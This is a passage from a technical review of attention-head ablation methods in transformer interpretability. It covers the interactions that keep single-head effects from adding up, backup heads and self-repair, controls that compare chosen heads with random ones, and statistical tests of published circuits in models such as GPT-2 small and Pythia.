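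### When an ablation helps one task and harms another

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, used tasks like those of Crosbie and Shutova but scored the two answers separately. They zeroed the attention of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the highest prefix-matching scores and measured recall, the share of sequences of each type that the model labels correctly. The table shows the changes in percentage points with ten examples in the prompt. In the centre-embedding task, the pattern is a mirrored sequence such as "X B V B X". Since half the sequences have a pattern, the change in accuracy is the mean of the two changes in recall.

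| Task | Heads removed | Recall with a pattern | Recall without a pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1% | −2.5 | −44.4 | −23 |
| Repetition | 3% | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 |
| Centre-embedding | 1% | +5.2 | −38.1 | −16 |
| Centre-embedding | 3% | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 |

Accuracy is only slightly lower after the 3% cut than after the 1% cut, but the recall for each class is very different. After the 1% cut, the model still labels nearly all the patterned sequences correctly but mislabels many of the others. After the 3% cut, it misses most of the patterns but does better on sequences without one.

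Doan and colleagues suggest that removing these heads reduces a bias towards detecting patterns. This explanation fits the 3% results but not the 1% results, where the errors go the other way. The gains are also weak evidence that the model classifies better, because a model that labelled everything "Bar" would have perfect recall on sequences without a pattern.

They compared the heads with *repetition neurons*, MLP neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. Zeroing 250 of these in the last fifth of Llama's layers lowered recall on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points. Zeroing the neurons and 3% of the heads together lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

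The effect of removing the late neurons on translation depended on the model. For German to English without examples, the BLEU score fell by 6.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B but rose by 2.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing neurons in Llama's middle layers reduced repetition in generated text and changed translation scores by less than one BLEU point, so they were a better target for reducing repetition.

An experiment on *off-by-one addition* shows more clearly that one ablation can have opposite effects. The examples in the prompt all give a sum that is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue the pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that an intact model did so 86% of the time after 16 examples. Removing six heads lowered this to 0% and raised the share of arithmetically correct sums from at most 14% to 100%. Removing six random heads had little effect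 on either score. The model needs the six heads to follow the prompt, but someone who tested only whether the sums were correct would conclude that removing them improves the model.

### Which findings depend on the metric

Removing a small, well-chosen group of heads can hurt performance on a task far more than removing the same number of random heads. Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, the compressed-sensing study and the off-by-one experiment all found this, in different models and with different ways of choosing the heads. The result also doesn't seem to depend on whether researchers replace the heads' outputs with zeros or with means.

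The task and the metric matter much more when researchers compare types of heads. Induction heads look essential when the answer is a label in the prompt, but almost irrelevant to large models when they have to produce a new answer.

The number of heads ablated also matters. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* replaced the outputs of each model's top five induction heads with their means, which removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repetition on random tokens. The ablation never eliminated the behaviour, even on the task that defines these heads, perhaps because other heads do the same work. A small effect on ordinary text after ablating five heads is therefore weak evidence that their function isn't needed to predict that text.

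There is still little evidence about general text. The results by token position show that removing function-vector heads makes ordinary predictions worse, and the drops on HellaSwag suggest the same for some programming and rhyming heads. Removing the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B caused no more detectable general damage than removing random heads, but this was tested only on benchmarks whose scores can fail to reflect a rise in loss. A more direct test would be to run the same ablated model on a few hundred thousand tokens of held-out text and report the change in loss, in nats, next to the change for random heads. This would take less compute than most of these benchmarks.

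## Backup heads and retraining: when a small or large effect misleads

A small effect from ablating a head is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because other components may perform the same function once the head is gone. A large effect shows that the trained model depends on the head, but a model trained without it might have learned the task another way. Researchers can look for backup components by ablating heads in combination, and for other ways of learning the task by training new models under constraints.

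### Why single-head effects do not add up

Suppose a model's induction loss is 0.2 nats with heads A and B intact and 3.0 nats with both removed. Removing both raises the loss by 2.8 nats, but removing only one could raise it by anything from zero to 2.8 nats.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| The heads contribute separately | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
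| The model needs both | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −2.8 |

The last column is the *interaction term*, the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

Redundant heads typically have a positive interaction, while heads that work in series, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it, typically have a negative one. If we ablated only one head at a time, we would dismiss both redundant heads as unimportant and count the same damage twice for the heads in series.

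A *keep-only-one* ablation removes every head in a group except one and measures how well the model performs. In a group of two, this is the same as removing the other head, but in a group of eight it removes seven. It measures what a head adds without the rest of the group, whereas removing only that head measures what it adds when the rest are present. Removing the whole group measures the total damage but not each head's share.

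Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide it. They average a head's added damage over every order in which one could remove the heads. For two heads,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_B) = \Delta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}I_{AB}.$$

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, so redundant heads no longer score zero. But each head gets 1.4 nats in all three rows of the table, so these values alone can't distinguish redundant heads from heads in series.

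Computing exact Shapley values requires the loss for every subset of heads, which means 2,048 evaluations for 11 heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Estimating them by removing the heads in 100 random orders would take about 14,400 evaluations, but many of these would be of models missing dozens of heads, which may behave quite differently from the intact model.

### Removing one induction head and keeping only one

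Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared the two kinds of ablation in a small two-layer, attention-only model. Each input shows two labelled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same class as one of them, and the model has to give the matching label. Because the labels change at random between sequences, the model can only find the answer by using the earlier examples in the input. The trained model was 99.99% accurate, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads.

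Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet when they removed the other seven heads and kept only the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%. Several weaker heads also did well alone, and the heads that attended more strongly to the correct label did better. Removing heads one at a time did not show how well each head could perform alone.

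The heads can be both additive, as Singh and colleagues call them, and redundant if their contributions to the logits add up but accuracy is near its ceiling. For example, the strongest head might add 4 to the correct label's logit relative to the wrong label's, and the other heads together might add another 4.

| Heads kept | Logit difference | Probability of the correct label | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
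| All | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| Strongest only | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| All but the strongest | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

The interaction is zero in logits but about 0.66 nats in loss, which is nearly the whole joint effect. The metric alone can therefore produce a large interaction, without any head changing what it does. Reporting the logit difference alongside the loss would help to distinguish this from real compensation.

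### Backup heads

In other cases, the remaining heads change their output. The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) identified eight *backup name movers*, which do part of this copying when the name movers are missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), reports that removing the three name movers changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

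Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

A backup that does nothing until another head fails looks exactly like an irrelevant head in single ablations. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of heads. If $\delta_u$ is the change in logits in the first case and $\delta_{u|S}$ the change in the second, then

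$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

The sum covers every interaction between $u$ and the removed heads, including those that involve three or more heads. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms for each candidate. Measuring them separately would take many ablations, but measuring their total takes only two runs per candidate, plus two runs that all candidates share.

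Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads by how much the size of their effect grew when the three name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

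Some of this success follows from how the backups were identified. The original study looked for heads whose direct effect on the names changed when researchers removed the name movers, and ranking heads by that change does even better, at 97%. Freezing the selected heads at their normal output while removing the name movers provides stronger evidence. The logit difference then fell sharply, so the change in these heads' output does preserve the behaviour.

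Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes and found self-repair on the full training distribution, not just on one sentence template. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. An effect measured on a few prompts could therefore be much too small or too large.

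### Rescaling and standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda identify the final normalisation step as one of two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. This step divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger.

For example, suppose the stream has 5 units in the direction of the correct answer and 12 in other directions, for a total length of 13. Up to a constant factor, the answer's logit is $5/13 = 0.38$. Removing a head that supplied 3 of the 5 units and 4 of the 12 leaves 2 and 8, with a length of 8.25. At the old scale the logit would fall to $2/13 = 0.15$, but after rescaling it is $2/8.25 = 0.24$, so rescaling repairs 38% of the head's direct effect. The share would be much smaller if the head wrote little in other directions.

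In the other mechanism, a few neurons in late layers normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they stop when the head is ablated. Copy suppression by head 10.7 of GPT-2 small can have a similar effect, because head 10.7 has less to suppress if an ablation weakens the earlier layers' prediction.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general, without any backup switching on. Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit difference, and a later one adds 1 minus 0.6 times the first one's output, which comes to −2. Removing the first component changes the second's contribution from −2 to +1, so the total falls from 3 to 1 and the measured effect is 2 instead of 5. The second component follows the same formula throughout, although the change in its output looks like a backup switching on.

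To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. They used pairs of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of its true-or-false judgment. They set these neurons to values between the one for the actual statement, $\lambda = 1$, and the one for the opposite statement, $\lambda = -1$. A component that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal is weak enough, then change. Standing opposition should instead give a straight line,

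$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ for components that oppose the signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions fairly well at two intermediate values, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

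These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Their claim to have found *the* mechanism is harder to accept, because they studied few behaviours and, in the four larger models, selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda, who removed whole heads on general text, but it means rescaling can't account for all self-repair. Gong and colleagues likewise found that their backup heads stood out more clearly when they held the normalisation fixed.

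The preprint *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers evidence for both opposition and backups. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, copy suppression fell almost to zero while the net response of the backup heads grew. But when they cut only the direct connections from those heads to the backups, the backups' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. At least part of the signal that triggers the backup response must therefore travel indirectly.

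The work by Ahmad and colleagues gives another reason to be careful with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to zero moves it past the value for "false" on true statements ($\lambda = -2$) and doubles the signal for "false" on false statements ($\lambda = 2$). The same ablation could therefore make later components appear to compensate on half of the data and do the opposite on the other half.

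### How many heads carry induction

Redundancy can also come from many heads performing the same function. Xu measured how strongly each of Pythia-410M's 384 heads attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Eleven heads attended to it at least 50 times as strongly as they would under uniform attention. Xu then removed heads and tested the model on 2,000 sequences in which a random pair A B appears once and the model has to predict B after a second A.

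| Heads removed | B is the top prediction | Sequences out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.85% | 17 |
| 8 | 0.10% | 2 |
| 11 | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy reaches zero only when all 11 heads are removed, which Xu takes as evidence that induction is spread over more heads in this model than in a smaller one. But removing 11 heads instead of 8 lowers the score by only two sequences, and Xu chose the 50-fold cutoff because it brought this score to zero. The task is also very hard for the intact model, which does far better when a long random sequence repeats, so zero accuracy here doesn't show how much induction would survive on an easier test. Xu shows no matched random control for this cut.

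The interaction is clearer in a model with 51 million parameters that Xu trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. Removing four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, which add up to 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer had almost no effect.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* looks for groups of related heads without choosing a behaviour first. It uses the same composition statistic that links previous-token heads to induction heads.

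1. Compute the statistic for every pair of heads in different layers, separately for the later head's queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small has 28,512 such connections.
2. Compare each score with others of the same type and the same distance in layers, and keep the unusually high ones. A statistical correction aims to limit false positives to 5%. This leaves 1,051 connections.
3. Group the heads with an algorithm that looks for more connections within groups than one would expect from how connected each head is.

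The result is five communities of 19 to 38 heads, plus 11 heads outside the connected part of the graph. One community of 30 heads includes the model's top five induction heads, the previous-token head 4.11 and two of the three name movers. The study then replaced the outputs of parts of this community with their means. The table shows how much of the model's gain from repetition each ablation removed. This gain is the loss on the first copy of a random sequence minus the loss on the second.

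| Heads ablated | Gain destroyed | Median for matched random heads | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together destroyed 72.9% of the gain, while their separate effects add up to only 15.4%. Judged by its effect alone, head 4.11, GPT-2 small's best-known previous-token head, would look nearly irrelevant to induction. The 24 heads wouldn't stand out either, because removing one of their five random control sets destroyed 36.1% of the gain.

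The sign of the interaction depends on how one divides the community. Between head 4.11 and the other 24 heads, it is +57.5 percentage points. Between the five induction heads and the remaining 25, it is −39.0, because their separate effects of 60.8% and 72.9% add up to far more than the joint effect of 94.7%. A negative value is almost inevitable there, since the model can lose little more than 100% of the gain. It could also reflect heads working in series, so "redundancy" doesn't fully describe the group.

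Removing the community also raises the loss on ordinary text, by half a nat. This figure and the induction result come from slightly different ablated models, because the replacement means came from ordinary text for one and from repeated random sequences for the other.

In other models, the same five-head ablation removed 60.0% of the gain in Pythia-160M, 63.7% in GPT-Neo-125M and 41.3% in Pythia-2.8B, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the other 42 heads in the corresponding community removed 75.4%. The study attributes the small effects to compensation. A simpler possibility is that larger models have more induction heads, many ranked just below fifth, so five heads make up a smaller part of the total.

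Large communities also make it hard to find a fair control. The community in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and fills more than half of each of 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads to match it. The study made up the shortfall with heads from the community itself. The resulting controls shared 222 heads with the community and destroyed 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as the community's 97.1%.

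This control provides little evidence because half of its heads come from the group under test. A second control removed 443 heads from outside the community, regardless of layer, and destroyed only 2.9%. That is strong evidence that the number of removed heads doesn't explain the damage, but it doesn't rule out that the choice of layers contributes.

### When a large effect is mistaken for necessity

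A large effect can make a component seem more necessary than it is. Removing the RoPE phase from one head of Pythia-410M raises the model's induction loss by 1.72 nats, which might suggest that a RoPE model needs the phase for induction. Li tested this by training small models that could hardly use the phase.

The models had two layers of four attention heads and no MLP layers. For each training sequence, Li drew a new random rule that assigns a next token to every token, so the model had to learn the rule from earlier in the sequence, which requires induction. The next token followed the rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Some models had learned position vectors and others had RoPE. Li added penalties to the training loss that pushed either the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix $M$ or the imaginary parts $\mathrm{Im}(M_t)$ towards zero, and trained five models with different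 random seeds in each condition.

| Position method | Penalised part | Typical extra training steps | Time to form the circuit, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Antisymmetric part of $M$ | 1,200 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | Antisymmetric part of $M$ | 600 | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | Imaginary parts | 400 | 1.4 times |

Every constrained model learned the task as well as the unconstrained ones and had strong previous-token and induction heads. The penalties worked, leaving an antisymmetric share of at most 0.006 in one case and essentially no imaginary part in the other. The delays look real despite the small samples, because in each condition with a symmetric $M$, all five constrained models took longer than all five unconstrained ones, which has a 1 in 252 probability of happening by chance.

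The models learned other ways to attend to the previous token. Without imaginary parts, a RoPE head's average score is a sum of cosines, which is the same at the previous and next positions but can still peak there. For example, $3.3\cos(\Delta/2) - \cos\Delta$ equals 2.30 at the current token, 2.36 at the previous one and 2.20 at the one before that. It is also 2.36 at the next token, but the mask blocks that position. Deleting the imaginary parts from a trained head, without retraining it, doesn't let the remaining cosines adjust in this way.

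Li separates three claims that a large ablation effect can seem to support. A trained model *depends* on a component if removing it does damage, which an ablation can show. A component can make a task *easier to learn*, which we can test by comparing training times with and without it. A component is *necessary* only if no model of the relevant kind can do the task without it, so a single model that does the task without the component refutes necessity. Damaging ablations can't prove necessity, however many there are.

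Proving necessity requires an argument about what the architecture can compute. One example is the argument that the standard induction mechanism needs two layers. It applies to any values of the weights, while an ablation tests only one set of values.

Singh and colleagues trained models with only one second-layer head allowed throughout training. Whichever of the eight heads they chose, the model still reached near-perfect performance, but it took somewhat longer. The extra induction heads seem to speed up learning without being necessary for the task.

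How much a model depends on particular heads can vary between copies of one architecture. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds. In one copy, removing four heads in the last two layers lowered retrieval accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. In another, removing the heads in the same positions left accuracy at 99.5%. A claim that "the model needs head 6.1" would therefore hold for only one of these two copies.

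The learning delays Li reports are harder to interpret than the fact that every model learned the task, because a penalty changes the training objective and might slow learning even if the penalised part were useless. Penalising an equally large but irrelevant part of $M$ would show how much of the delay comes from the penalty itself. In a companion study Li mentions, encouraging the symmetric solution instead of banning the alternative slowed learning by a factor of only 1.3, so the 2.9-fold delay partly reflects the method.

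It is also unclear whether larger models follow the same pattern. With learned position vectors, Li's small models formed the circuit fastest with an antisymmetric match, yet the previous-token heads of GPT-2 and similar models look mostly symmetric after far more training. The experiment refutes necessity for these small models on this task, but it doesn't show how long a model the size of GPT-2 would take to learn induction under the same constraints.

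## Comparing the effect with random heads and random networks

If removing five heads raises the loss on a task by 0.4 nats, we can't tell whether those heads matter for the task in particular. Removing any five heads might do the same, or these five might matter for every text. A *control* is a second measurement that should give a similar result if one of these other explanations is true. An effect counts as specific only if it is clearly larger than in the controls.

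### Controls within the trained model

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, a single-author preprint from October, applied several controls to the same five heads of GPT-2 small. The task is a short version of induction in which the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and picked the five whose removal did the most damage on 100 examples. On 100 new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average.

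Measuring the selected heads on new examples guards against mistaking noise for a real effect. If no head had any effect and the measurements contained only independent, normally distributed noise, the best five of 144 heads would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the examples used to pick them. On new examples, their average would be about zero.

Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from anywhere in the model. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and none reached 0.412, so removing five heads does not usually do this much damage. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, averaged 0.051 nats, and again none reached 0.412. This rules out depth as the whole explanation for the chosen heads' effect. The second comparison was needed because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers.

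Both controls are easier to pass than they look. The ranking of heads was almost the same on the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the best five on one half were bound to be among the best on the other. Very few of the about 481 million possible sets of five heads in GPT-2 small could beat those five. The result mostly confirms that some heads reliably matter more than others. Huang also averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together.

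A stricter control uses heads that write equally large vectors, since a large vector can disrupt later layers whatever information it carries. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) applies this control to heads selected in Pythia-410M. For each selected head, it draws one head at random from the four in the same layer with the most similar output norm. Those four include the selected head itself, which is therefore drawn about a quarter of the time. This makes the control harder to beat than Huang's layer-matched sets, which exclude the chosen heads.

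An experimenter can also choose control heads whose removal raises general loss about as much as removing the target heads does. Xu's small retrieval model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* allows this comparison, although Xu matched the control heads only on number and layer. Removing the four retrieval heads raised general loss from 1.706 to 1.823 nats, and removing the four control heads raised it to 1.802. Only removing the retrieval heads harmed retrieval, so general importance can't explain the damage.

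Huang tested for general disruption more directly by scoring the same heads on an unrelated task, simple addition problems. Removing the five heads raised the loss on addition by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the increase on the copying task. The difference of 0.139 nats was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a rerun with 500 examples per task it shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). So there is little evidence that these heads have a role specific to copying. They include neither the previous-token head 4.11 nor any of the three best-known induction heads.

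Addition is a weak control task here, because GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right even when intact. The fall in log-probability can't represent the loss of a skill the model never had. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), another preprint, uses several control tasks and subtracts the largest damage on any of them:

$$S_h = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{k \neq \text{target}} \Delta_k.$$

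A head then scores well only if removing it doesn't harm any other task. But the maximum tends to grow with the number of noisy control tasks, so scores from studies with different numbers of tasks are not comparable.

None of these controls can detect a bug in the ablation itself. In an existing program, Huang found code that was meant to zero one head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, after $W_O$ had mixed all the heads. The resulting effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Random controls run with the same code would have had the same fault.

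### Twelve comparisons in larger models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a single-author preprint from June, Xu (2026) compared chosen heads with random ones across three models and four tasks. The models were Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters for each token.

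The tasks are:

- indirect-object identification;
- *greater-than*, where the model completes a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year;
- *successor*, where it continues a sequence of days, months or numbers;
- *variable binding*, where it recalls which of two cities a named person lives in.

For each task, Xu picked heads by where they attend. The greater-than heads, for example, are the five that attend most strongly from the final position to the last two digits of the first year. Xu replaced the heads' outputs with their means and measured how often the correct answer was still the model's top prediction. For the first three tasks, Xu repeated this with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. For variable binding, Xu used only one random set per model.

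The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Heads removed | Change | Random sets, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, greater-than | attend to the first year | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMoE, indirect object | name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo, successor | attend to the current token | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Pythia, successor | attend to the current token | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
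| Pythia, indirect object | name movers | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |

The greater-than result for Pythia is the clearest, with a gap of 69 points. Since the intact model is right 99.6% of the time, the random sets may have made it less confident without changing its top answer, but this could hardly account for so large a gap.

The drop for OLMo on the successor task is larger, at 81 points, but it is weaker evidence about the chosen heads. Removing five random heads from the same layer causes an average drop of 57.5 points. The drop for the chosen heads exceeds that average by only 23 points, or 1.3 standard deviations of the random results.

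Xu summarises these comparisons as ratios, such as 34 to 1 for OLMoE's name movers. Here too, a denominator near zero makes the ratio unreliable. The ten random draws have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5.1, so the standard error of the mean is 1.6. A true mean of −3 would be compatible with the data and would lower the ratio to about 6 to 1.

In Pythia, removing the name movers raises accuracy by 7 points, even though these heads attend to the correct name. Removing the S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and suppress it, lowers accuracy by 33 points. Removing both groups lowers it by 53 points and makes the model score the wrong name above the correct one on average. The name movers evidently help when the S-Inhibition heads are removed, so the 7-point gain doesn't show that they contribute nothing.

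### Xu's five outcome categories

Xu sorts the results into five categories.

1. A *primary cause* has the largest effect of any group tested in that model, and at least three times the effect of random heads.
2. A *secondary cause* also has at least three times the random effect, typically 10 points or more, but another group matters more.
3. A *correlate* has the expected attention pattern, but removing it does little or no damage.
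4. An *interferer* makes the model worse, so removing it helps.
5. A *null* has an effect within about one standard deviation of the random mean, or at most twice the random effect.

The only component that clearly interferes is a group of five Pythia heads that attend to both cities in the variable-binding task. Removing them raises accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads lowers it by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five alone also raises accuracy, by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attend mostly to the first token of the text, and Xu suggests that what they write from there competes with the correct answer.

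Xu does not apply the thresholds consistently. OLMo's successor heads have 1.4 times the random effect, which would make them a null, but Xu lists them as that model's main cause. Xu lists OLMo's name movers, with a ratio of 1.8, as a partial secondary cause. The categories are useful descriptions, but their counts depend on judgment.

The main conclusion, that no two of the 12 combinations share the same primary group *at the same effect size*, is also weaker than it sounds, because effect sizes almost never match exactly. Previous-token heads are the primary group in five of the 12 combinations, including three of the four for OLMoE. Still, the study provides good evidence that researchers shouldn't assume a circuit from one model will matter in another.

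In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition heads changed accuracy on the indirect-object task by less than a point, which alone would have looked like a null result, but the average logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. At those averages, the correct name goes from about 52 times as probable as the other name to 2.6 times. Xu interprets this as evidence that the name movers determine which name wins and the S-Inhibition heads by how much. The results for the ten random sets include only accuracy, however, so they don't show how much removing random heads would narrow the margin.

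### Can GPT-2 small do the indirect-object task?

Xu left GPT-2 out of the comparison because the version with 124 million parameters supposedly can't do the indirect-object task. According to the preprint, the correct name was the top prediction on only 13% of prompts and ranked above the other name on 57%, little better than guessing.

This conflicts with the study that introduced the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a mean probability of 49% for that name. A 2026 preprint, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

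Xu does not name the GPT-2 checkpoint, so the cause of the discrepancy is unknown. The prompts have nearly the same wording as the original ones, so different weights or an error in preparing the prompts seems more likely than a real weakness in the model. The two other studies are strong evidence that OpenAI's GPT-2 small can do the task, and Xu's figures shouldn't count against the circuit found in it.

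### How many random draws a p-value needs

Random draws give a p-value directly. Suppose $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the effect of the chosen heads and $T_b$ is the effect of random set $b$, out of $B$ sets. Huang and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing, both use

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The numerator is the number of random sets that did at least as well as the chosen heads, plus 1 for the chosen heads themselves. Without this added 1, a study with too few draws could report a p-value of zero.

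With $B$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Huang's p = 0.001 means that none of 1,000 random sets matched the chosen heads, and more draws might have given a smaller value. With ten draws the minimum is 1/11, or 0.091, so none of Xu's comparisons could reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, not even the one with −69 points for the chosen heads and zero for all ten random draws. The test needs at least 19 draws to reach 0.05 and at least 99 to reach 0.01.

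Testing several groups requires more draws. With 12 tests, a Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving about 0.004, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 draws. More draws also make the estimated p-value more precise. If the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error is 0.022 with 100 draws and 0.007 with 1,000.

Early layers need especially many random draws because a few heads there can be vital to everything the model does. All five of OLMo's successor heads are in the first layer, which leaves 11 heads for the controls. Suppose removing one of these 11 lowers the score by 70 points and removing the others has no effect. A random set of five includes the vital head 45% of the time, so the controls would have a mean change of −32 and a standard deviation of 35, although the change for each set would be either 0 or −70. Here, a list of the individual results is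 more useful than a mean.

Pythia's successor controls are somewhat similar, ranging from −73 to +1. At least one of the ten random sets did almost twice as much damage as the chosen heads, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/11, or 0.18. Xu first ran a single control, which did only 3.4 points of damage and made the chosen heads look 11 times as damaging as random ones. With ten controls, the ratio fell to 1.8.

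Xu attributes this noise to the first layer, but Pythia's chosen heads are all in later layers, some of them in the three layers just above it. The noise may also arise because some random sets include previous-token heads. Removing those heads lowers Pythia's score on the successor task by 28 points.

### Testing a whole circuit

Random controls can also help evaluate a complete circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined six published circuits, which they defined as sets of connections between heads and MLP layers. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The induction circuit and a *docstring* circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's description, came from toy models. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

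Shi and colleagues wrote three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do.

- *Equivalence.* The circuit running alone should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half. The test tolerates anything between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence.* After the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input should be statistically independent of the full model's score on it.
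- *Minimality.* Removing any one connection should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant connection would. To obtain irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one connection from each.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
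| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even though it reproduces the model almost perfectly. If it scored 0.01 lower than the full model on every input, it would fail because it would never outscore the full model. The failures of minimality are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

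Passing any of the three tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because the null hypothesis in each is that the circuit is ideal. A small sample therefore makes it easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit.

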